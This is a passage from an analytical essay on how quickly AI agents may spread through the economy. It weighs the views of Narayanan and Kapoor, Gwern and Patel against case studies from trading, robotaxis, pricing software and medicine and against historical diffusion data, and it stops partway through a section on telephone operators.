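Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a lot of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that employees have it but nobody has written it down. An agent would need much of this knowledge, but AI developers can't collect it from the internet, and each organisation may have to teach its own. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who spends time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a separate training programme for each small task in each laboratory when a person can simply learn the task.

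Reorganisation adds a cost that differs from firm to firm, as it did when factory owners had to redesign whole buildings to benefit from electric motors. A start-up with no old processes to replace has a much lower threshold for adoption than a bank with processes built up over 40 years.

Adoption also depends on price and on the supply of computing power. Gwern gives the example of Google Translate. Google had a much better neural translation system in the laboratory, but had to offer translation free to everyone, so it couldn't release the system until its own specialised chips made each translation almost costless. The system had practically no economic value until then, but once released it reached a very large number of people at once. Supply depends partly on forecasts of demand. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel that he spends cautiously on data centres because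 even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). If many suppliers are that cautious and demand grows faster than they expect, some buyers will have to wait or pay more, however useful the models are.

Law differs from the other causes of uneven adoption because better AI may not overcome it. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone keeps a person in that decision even if the software makes fewer mistakes than managers do. Such rules keep some work from agents however capable they become, so agents' share of the work would level off below 100%. The rules still allow AI as a tool, so an employer under such a ban might report heavy use of AI in its personnel office. Liability is a less absolute barrier. A doctor who can be sued for malpractice will wait longer than a copywriter to use an agent, but a long record of good results, or an insurer willing to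 cover the agent, could shorten the wait.

### Frictions that agents might remove

In 2022, Gwern listed about a dozen frictions to explain the shortage of visibly new AI products, including scarce chips and corporate caution. He argued that few people knew how to apply deep learning, so a field such as weather forecasting might have had hardly anyone trying. People also take a long time to think of uses for a new technology, and Gwern joked that most workplaces were still working out what to do with spreadsheets. In his account, the companies that owned the best models sold access on restrictive terms or not at all, and some cancelled products for fear of criticism. He also listed chip makers' strategic mistakes, research funders who spent their money elsewhere, and methods so immature that they wasted much of the available computing power.

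Agents could plausibly reduce the first group themselves. An agent that writes software can connect a model to a firm's database, which used to require a specialist. An agent with access to a firm's records could look for tasks worth automating and try them out. Letting the system act also removes, by definition, the human bottleneck that Gwern blames for the limits of tools. Software offers some evidence for this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. But the people who build Claude Code are experts in AI, so the figure shows that agents can do a lot of the work where experts are already available. It is weaker evidence about a weather office with no AI staff.

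The chip shortage is likely to get worse if agents succeed, because an agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question. Companies could also become more cautious, because a system that sends payments can embarrass its owner in more ways than a system that drafts text. Access to AI has become much easier since 2022 because companies chose to sell it, not because of anything agents did.

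If agents remove the frictions of skill and labour, then supply, permission and trust will account for more of the remaining delay. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the spread of a technology. So agents could speed up their own adoption considerably at first but very little later.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

*AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages: the invention of new methods, the innovation that turns them into products, adoption, and diffusion. Narayanan's slides on the argument pair each stage with its own measure: benchmarks for invention, studies of how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for adoption, and economic indicators for diffusion.

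Narayanan and Kapoor say that researchers at the first stage tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when the field neglected neural networks for decades. They regard this as only a possible limit on progress, and say their case for slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

They give more weight to the limits on products. A game-playing program could practise against itself and reach superhuman chess within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving provides better data, but the loop took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. They expect milder versions of this in customer service and travel booking, where mistakes do less harm, but still too much for an agent to learn by making thousands of them. New scientific or social knowledge may require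 experiments on people, and societies won't let developers run as many of those as they like. Benchmarks don't capture most of these limits. The bar exam, for example, measures recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, so a model's high score is little evidence of the skills that lawyers use at work.

As evidence that adoption is slow in high-stakes work, they cite their own survey of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most of these systems used statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They also describe a sepsis prediction system made by the company Epic, which did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already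 prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

The sepsis case is good evidence that caution is worthwhile. The survey is harder to interpret, because old methods may survive where new ones predict hardly any better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict many human affairs. If that is true of reoffending, an agency that still uses a simple formula has little to gain from switching, so it isn't decades behind.

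For work that isn't high-stakes, "AI as Normal Technology" relies on the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market product, but each owner had paid a high price and may have used the machine far more than people now use generative AI. The paper argues that generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

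Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the competition argument. They write that if a person must approve every action of an AI system, most of the benefit of automation is lost, and either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the business. They expect oversight by other means, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Systems overseen this way are still agents, so Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Gwern about the direction but disagree about the speed and about how much control people will keep.

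Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to preserve a good deal of control, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. By the break-even rule, this works only when the firm pays for its own errors. They recognise this problem, listing industries that competed by cutting safety, among them meatpacking, mining and steamboats, and say that this competition ended when regulation made companies bear the cost.

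#### The later clarifications

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their core claim that a long causal chain connects more capable AI to its effects on society. People can intervene at many points along the chain, and many of the limits lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. They deny that their forecast depends on AI progress stalling. They call it strange that some readers moved toward their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, since their argument was never about the pace of new models. They add that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't move anyone away from their view either.

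They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't change how those people work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks like transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

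Use of the thinking models rose sharply when GPT-5 added a switch that chose the right kind of model automatically. People had used them less because they had to pick them from a menu, not because the models were useless. This supports the claim that friction can hide capability, but it also shows that one software update can remove a friction that had lasted for nearly a year. Updates can create friction too. When users complained about losing the "personality" of an older model, Narayanan called it "a whole new switching cost", according to O'Reilly.

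#### The critics

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that we can learn about institutions from slow adoption, but very little about the technology. It also argues that AI should be compared with smartphones, search and social media, which took off within years, rather than with the PC. It adds that a survey of adults misses use through companies' own software and probably misses the heaviest individual users. These criticisms of the survey are fair, but the missing business use would have to be very large to turn 3.5% of working hours into a transformed economy.

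The essay's larger objection is that past technologies are the wrong guide, because electricity and computers helped people think and act, while AI can do the thinking itself. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how quickly AI will be adopted, since courts would still have to accept filings from an AI that can do a lawyer's thinking.

*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts post, raises two objections that bear on speed. First, earlier technologies forced workplaces to change around them, but a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the workplace as it is. Second, competition could overcome caution if nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries adopt early and beat the rest, much as Uber ignored taxi laws and grew. In the threshold model, the first objection narrows the spread and the second lowers the average. The post reduces the disagreement to a prediction that no fast path leads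 to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and an expectation that people will choose to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. The expectation about people's choices is the weaker of the two if competition works as Gwern describes.

### Weak links

Even wide adoption can have little effect on economic statistics. The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back output because nobody has automated them yet. If a product needs many different tasks, doing some of them infinitely well does not make up for slowness in the others.

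Suppose that a product needs ten tasks and that each takes a worker one hour. If AI does five of the tasks at no cost, the worker can finish a product in five hours and output per worker doubles. If AI does a share *a* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

If AI takes over 5% of tasks, output rises by about 5%. Spread over five years, that would add roughly one percentage point a year to growth, which would be easy to attribute to other causes. At 80% of tasks, output is five times as high, and at 90% it is ten times as high. The gains come late because each task that AI takes over leaves fewer for people to spend their time on. They would be smaller if displaced workers couldn't do the remaining tasks, and larger if firms could redesign the product to need fewer of those tasks.

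Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor report in the *Guide* that they repeatedly find AI speeding up parts of a workflow that were not the bottleneck, since earlier software had already delivered most of the gains there. They also find that regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

Weak links therefore make productivity figures a poor test of how capable AI is. Where the only task left to a person is approving the work, weak links also strengthen the argument that competition pushes industry toward autonomous agents, because approval is then the whole bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor call eliminating such steps an "ever-present temptation", although they expect the risks to discourage it.

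### Patel's alternative: the models aren't good enough

In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel calls blaming slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for the models. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky because it's hard to tell good candidates from bad ones. An AI with human abilities would be much easier to take on, he says, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and a firm that was happy with one copy could start another. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants join an economy immediately if new workers take so long to absorb. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. He concludes that the models can't do the work.

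He thinks they lack the ability to learn on the job, which researchers call continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is difficult. A model stores information in numerical weights that developers set during training, and a user's correction doesn't change them. If developers retrain the model on something new, it tends to lose old information abruptly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model starts each job without the hundreds of small corrections that an employee picks up in six months at a firm, unless someone has written them down.

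Developers have partial substitutes for continual learning. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* discusses whether a model could keep six months of work in its context, the text it can take into account at one time, and so not need new weights. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes large collections of notes that software inserts into the context when they seem relevant, but calls them clumsy. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would have a satisfying solution in 2026, while Patel wrote at the end of 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

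Patel put his charge to Amodei in a 2026 interview. Amodei answered that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, yet the company still had to do a lot of selling. These figures don't settle the dispute, because such fast growth suggests the product is useful, but the total seems too small for a product that can replace office workers.

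Revenue is a weak measure of usefulness because competition between AI companies pushes prices far below the wages that AI replaces. If a system does for $1 what a worker did for $40, its maker's revenue understates the value of the work by a factor of 40. That would explain part of Patel's gap, but nowhere near four orders of magnitude.

The comparison with hiring is convincing for an AI that can do everything an employee can, but less convincing for present systems. A new employee arrives in a firm that already has contracts, supervisors, references and rules about who is responsible for a mistake, and few firms have anything comparable for an agent. In some cases, people also didn't use a model that was plainly good enough. Second Thoughts describes a scientific paper on toxic kitchen utensils that gave 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. A model available in late 2024 found the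 error when someone asked it to check the arithmetic, which probably took about a minute, but hardly any researchers were running such checks. Together with the neglected thinking models, this counts against the claim that friction explains nothing. It doesn't refute Patel's main claim, because checking arithmetic is a much smaller task than doing a whole job.

The two explanations also imply different futures. If one missing ability keeps nearly every firm below its threshold, the thresholds lie close together, and adoption should stay low and then jump. For example, if the average threshold is 12 doublings away, with a spread of 3, and capability rises by three doublings a year, adoption is 2% after two years, 16% after three, 50% after four and 84% after five. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar prediction of a future that is "highly unevenly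 distributed until suddenly parts of it aren't anymore". Patel himself expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with competitors soon copying each advance, which would make the jump less sudden. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies widely spread thresholds and long delays, so adoption would rise slowly even after the missing ability arrived.

Patel has since become more optimistic about the technology. In late 2025 he expected AI with human-like learning within a decade or two. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but still says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

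### Can the "unevenly distributed" reply be wrong?

The reply, as people commonly use it, is hard to refute. It is consistent with an adoption rate of 1%, 10% or 50%, and someone can always find a firm or laboratory where the future seems to have arrived. But technologies that have not caught on had enthusiastic early users too. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the Segway, 3D printers and virtual reality as products that drew great excitement and have more or less fizzled so far. A person who visited only the early users of each would have expected everyone else to follow.

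Narayanan and Kapoor's position has a similar weakness. They call their thesis "almost tautological" and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. A claim that AI will have large effects at some speed, after several stages, is compatible with almost any evidence. Their forecast that this will take decades is much easier to disprove. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves, and they plan to turn their agent leaderboard into a warning system that would detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If the economic effects followed within a year or two of such a warning, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

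The reply can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand where agents will spread first and how fast. The threshold model predicts both. Agents should take over early where mistakes do little harm, results are easy to check and the law is permissive, and late where a mistake can kill someone. If capability keeps rising steadily and adoption goes from 10% to 15% in one year, adoption should reach about 22% in the next year and 30% in the year after that. If adoption reaches only 16% in the next year, a defender can say that progress slowed or that new laws raised the thresholds, but each of those claims can be checked separately. A defender who finds evidence for neither, and still says that the future is merely unevenly distributed, is no longer making a prediction.

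## Case studies: industries where software moved from advising to acting

Past handovers from people to software offer some evidence on where agents take over first, and on whether competition is the cause.

### High-frequency trading

In the early 1980s Thomas Peterffy, an options trader in New York, used a computer to calculate what each option was worth. He took the printed values to the exchange floor, where people decided what to buy. By 1987 he had wired a computer to a Nasdaq stock market terminal so it could place orders itself. According to Christopher Steiner's *Automate This* (2012), Nasdaq objected, saying traders had to enter orders on the keyboard, so Peterffy's engineers built a machine with rubber fingers to type them.

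The rest of the market took about two decades to follow. According to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021), people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, but nearly all trading in the main markets is now electronic. Trading became cheaper over the same period.

Aquilina and his co-authors also measured how much speed is worth. When a price moves on one exchange, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date. Traders race to reach them, and the winner makes a nearly certain profit. Ordinary market records show only the winners, but the researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed orders, so they could also see the losers. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed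 companies, had 537 races a day. Most often the winner was only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) ahead of the next trader, and the average race was worth about £2. But races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The researchers estimated that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so a firm that had a trader approve each order would lose every race. Competition therefore rules out human approval in this part of the market, although the exchanges' own rules determine how much a microsecond matters. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. If they matched orders in batches instead, a tiny lead would win nothing, and the researchers estimate that investors' cost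 of trading would fall by 17%. Even then, a person would be too slow to approve orders for batches a tenth of a second apart.

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US stock-market regulator, traces the loss to an incomplete software installation:

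- Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market, and a technician missed one server.
- The missed server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on.
- The old code relied on a counter to tell it when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server went on sending orders.
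- Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too.

Knight's system made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, it had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats the loss as an unsurprising result of taking people out of the loop, because the few who remain struggle to find a fault and intervene in time. The regulator's findings suggest a somewhat different lesson. Knight's main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it and couldn't raise an alarm or stop the orders. A second technician could have checked the installation without slowing trading, and an automatic limit could have blocked orders once the firm's exposure grew too large. SEC rules already required such limits but didn't require a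 person to approve each order.

Knight merged with a competitor within a year, and the industry kept its automated trading. High-frequency firms and other non-bank market makers accounted for close to 45% of consolidated share volume in 2025, according to the trade publication Markets Media. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that automated trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of stress. Programmers wrote most of the software in this history by hand rather than training it on data.

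### Data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI subsidiary, announced a machine-learning system that recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres. Human operators carried out the recommendations. The companies reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, but operators found that this work took too much effort and supervision.

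Two years later, the companies announced that the software was changing the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would save the most energy within safety limits. Local equipment checked each instruction again before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. Savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system collected more data. These figures and the earlier 40% come from different tests, so they don't show how much Google gained by letting the software make the changes itself.

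Nothing in the companies' account suggests that a rival forced the change. Google wanted to use less electricity and its operators wanted less work, and these reasons would have been enough even without competitors. Conditions were also favourable because results came back within minutes and the local equipment could reject a dangerous instruction.

Jim Gao, who led the work at Google, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells similar control systems to other companies. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind and Google researchers reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests at two commercial sites. Direct control therefore worked outside Google's own buildings, though it saved less energy than a buyer might have expected from the 2018 announcement.

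### YouTube's recommender

YouTube's recommender is a less clear case. The version its engineers described in 2016 learned to predict which video a person would watch next, then ranked the candidates by expected viewing time. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a replacement based on REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The new system treated each recommendation as an action and learned from its reward, the viewing that followed.

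It had to learn mostly from recommendations that older systems had made. The engineers corrected for this by weighting each past recommendation by

$$\frac{\text{probability that the new system would make it}}{\text{probability that the old system made it}}$$

If the new system would show a video three times as often as the old one did, training counts the result three times. In live tests, each of the main corrections raised viewing time by less than 1%, a valuable gain on a site with billions of users.

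The new method still left the choice of video to the viewer. YouTube had taken over part of that choice in 2015, when it turned on autoplay by default and the software started the next video unless the viewer stopped it. Competition for people's attention probably encouraged that change, but it required only a new default setting and no advance in machine learning.

YouTube has since limited the recommender. In 2019 it began recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, after critics accused the system of leading viewers toward extreme material. In 2021 it turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. The learning method has also changed again. In 2025 Google researchers described PLUM, which adapts a language model to generate a code for the video it recommends and trains it on records of what people watched. This is closer to predicting the next video than to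 learning from rewards, so the 2019 shift to reinforcement learning doesn't look permanent.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report price changes to a public register almost immediately, so software can follow every nearby competitor. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No record existed of which stations had bought it, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps and with faster responses to rivals. Since stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, they also used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

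A 2020 working paper reports that fuel stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost, by about 9% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no such gain. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to start price wars.

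Simulations partly support this reading. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One proposed explanation is that the programs explore too little to discover that undercutting rivals is profitable, since prices fall when the programs are forced to explore more.

In the German case, a station that adopted the software alone gained no margin and its rival lost none, so the rival was under little pressure to follow. Once both had adopted, each earned more at its customers' expense. This doesn't fit the usual competition argument, in which an adopter undercuts its rivals until they copy it or close. A practice can therefore spread among competing firms because it makes them compete less, so higher profits among adopters aren't enough to show that the software does the job better.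 The researchers inferred adoption from prices, though, so they could not see whether a manager still approved some of the changes.

### Human and computer chess teams

In 1998, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Over the next few years, players began letting the programs propose moves and chose among them. In 2005, two amateurs running several ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters, so skill in managing programs could still beat skill at chess. By around 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the humans on the other side made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People's main role now is to prepare opening moves before the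 game.

The human role thus shrank greatly in about ten years. This figure is approximate because the essay summarizes the change without counting games. Chess suits programs unusually well because it has fixed rules, a clear result within hours and no harm from a loss. Even so, ordinary tournaments still ban computer help, and audiences still follow human players. Programs took over only in events that allowed them, because most people who pay for chess are not paying for the strongest possible moves.

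### Robotaxis

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Around 2013 it tested a car that drove itself on motorways while an employee watched the road. Cameras in the cars filmed employees using their phones and sleeping, as John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017. The company gave up on versions that needed a human supervisor, and in 2020 it opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

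Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). In February 2026 it gave more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, and by the end of October it operated in 15 US cities. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 Waymo vehicles, and the fleet has grown since. The ride-hailing company Uber (2026) expects its app to have about 700 driverless cars from partners, including Waymo, by the end of 2026 and over 2,000 in 2027.

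These numbers are still tiny compared with all travel. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, using the state regulator's data. California has about 39 million residents. If each makes two or three trips a day, Waymo carries roughly one trip in 2,000, even in the state where it is best established. Its 4.08 million California rides from July to September equal about a thousandth of the 4.06 billion trips, including deliveries, that Uber reported worldwide.

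Growth has been uneven over time as well as between places. September's rides were up 50% on a year earlier, but the quarter's total was 3% below the previous quarter's. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the weak summer. Someone who looked only at the July and August figures might have concluded that demand had peaked.

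Permits determine where robotaxis may carry passengers, regardless of what the software can do. In August, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The number of census tracts in Waymo's filing then rose from 1,796 to 6,298, although the company said it would open the new areas gradually. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

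Regulators can also stop a company. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Officials said Cruise had withheld part of the video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, while Waymo continued to expand. The market and the regulator both punished the safety failure severely, as the break-even argument predicts when the responsible firm bears the cost.

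Waymo's safety record is good so far, but the evidence is limited. The company reported 201 collisions in California from July to September, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that Hubbard compares. That count includes even minor contact, and there is no comparable count for human drivers. Waymo's own researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports 300 million autonomous miles. US drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so they would have only three or four over that distance, too few to show whether Waymo's fatality record is better.

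Lower costs can't explain the expansion yet. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, calculates that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and an internet business, lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue from July to September. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, and remote staff helped about four times per 100 rides. Asianet Newsable's *UBER CEO Targets 700 Fully Driverless Vehicles By Year-End* reports that Uber's chief executive told CNBC driverless rides still earn the company less than human-driven ones, though he expects them to catch up. Investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February to fund growth because they expect robotaxis to become cheaper than drivers. Rivalry may well be speeding up that investment, but robotaxi firms haven't yet shown that they can win business from human drivers at a profit.

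### Where software still advises

Writers on automation choose examples such as trading and chess because software took over there. Such examples can explain how software moves from advising to acting, but not how often it does. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list the industries that used advisory software in some past year, regardless of what happened later, and count those where software took over.

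Breast-cancer screening would have been a candidate for the move from advising to acting in 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a program that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a radiologist to examine. Nearly three decades later, American radiologists still read the scans, partly because the early software performed poorly. Joshua Fenton and colleagues found in 2007 that clinics using it had more false alarms and no clear improvement in detecting cancer. The software spread anyway, helped by extra payments from insurers.

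AI has reduced radiologists' work without replacing them. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, which Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, AI sorted the mammograms so that most needed only one radiologist instead of the usual two. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the trial found at least as many cancers, but a radiologist still looked at every scan. A missed cancer may not come to light for years and can kill the patient, so mistakes are hard to learn from and do serious harm. The law also holds doctors responsible for diagnoses, and American insurers pay for a doctor's reading. A clinic that dropped the radiologist would save a salary but could lose the fee, so competition puts much less pressure on clinics to automate the job fully.

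The property website Zillow moved from advising on house prices to acting on them, then went back to advice. It had published automated estimates of home values for over a decade before it began buying homes in 2018, using its pricing models to help set offers. In 2021 it wrote down the value of its homes by about $300 million in a single quarter and closed the home-buying business. Staff had also helped set the offers, so the losses weren't due to the software alone. Zillow still publishes its estimates, and an error of $20,000 in one of them costs the company almost nothing.

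Medicine has some exceptions too. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides, without a specialist reading them, whether to refer the patient. It was meant for ordinary clinics, many of which had no eye specialist to replace.

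## History and firm data: how fast competition spreads a technology

Trading and chess are poor guides to how fast a technology usually spreads, because the software won in both. Economists have measured the spread of several other technologies from start to finish, as well as what firms lose when a rival adopts first.

### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines of maize. It yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn, and Iowa's farmers went from planting it on 6% of their corn land in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a study of 31 US states, summarised its spread with an S-shaped curve:

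$$P = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here *P* is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling where the share levels off, *b* is the speed of the rise and *a* sets when it happens. If the ceiling is 100%, the same curve solves the market-share equation for firms that use agents. In that case *b* equals *s* + *m*, where *s* is the adopters' growth advantage and *m* is the rate of imitation. The last column of the table is calculated from *b*.

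| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Speed (*b*) | Ceiling (*K*) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Ohio | 1937 | 0.69 | 100% | 6.4 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Profit explains much of the difference in speed. A 15% to 20% increase in yield adds 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that yields 20. Farmers switched faster where yields were high and corn fields were large.

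The starting dates depended more on supply. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn to plant. Good hybrids reached the Midwest in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. Alabama farmers weren't using hybrid seed in 1940 because nobody sold a suitable kind. Some firms may likewise not use AI agents because nobody has built a reliable one for their trade.

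Some of the unevenness was lasting, not just a delay in adoption. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that adoption in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at 30% to 60%, because hybrid seed didn't pay there except on better or irrigated land.

In Iowa, the odds that an acre of corn was planted with hybrid seed rose 2.8-fold each year. Farmers with the better seed couldn't have bought out their neighbours nearly that fast, so nearly all of the spread came from farmers switching seed on land they already worked. Hybrid seed gave them a bigger harvest, so they had reason to switch whether or not their neighbours did. The Iowa figures therefore show how quickly people adopt a profitable technology, but they are weak evidence of selection pressure.

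Hybrid seed was also unusually easy to try. A farmer could plant one field with it, compare the harvest and farm the rest as before. Almost nobody planted all their corn land with it the first time, so the share of farmers using it rose faster than the share of corn land planted with it. An agent that sorts invoices might spread the same way, with firms first trying it on a small batch that a clerk can check against the old method.

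The curve is much less useful for forecasting. Griliches estimated each ceiling by trying values until the plotted data formed a straight line, which he could do because most states had nearly finished switching. When adoption is at 2% or 3%, a curve that will stop at 30% looks almost the same as one that will reach 100%.

### Electric motors

Electricity, one of the precedents for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion, took several decades to spread through factories. American manufacturers began using electric motors to drive machines around 1883. Motors provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

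Early electric motors changed little about how a factory worked. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how owners first replaced only the engine. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later factories gave each small group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had one. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

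The large gains in productivity came late. Output per hour in US manufacturing rose 12% from 1909 to 1919 and 72% over the next ten years, according to the figures that Devine uses. Electric motors already supplied half the power in manufacturing by 1919, so an economist judging electricity by that year's productivity statistics would have badly underrated it.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow start of electrification largely to old factories that still worked. Replacing a serviceable building just to make better use of electric motors didn't pay, and power companies' prices fell substantially only after about 1914. They also attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s partly to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before, so employers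 had more reason to organise work well. The delay before 1919 therefore doesn't show that a technology with disappointing early results will succeed if people wait long enough.

Devine calls the change from steam to electric drive perhaps the most rapid and complete of all energy transitions. Thirty years is fast for replacing a country's factories, but it would be very slow for adopting software that runs on computers firms already own.

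### Telephone operators

The telephone exchange is a closer parallel to AI agents, because a machine took over a person's job. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch to do this work. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied why AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, took until 1978 to finish replacing operators with such switches. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

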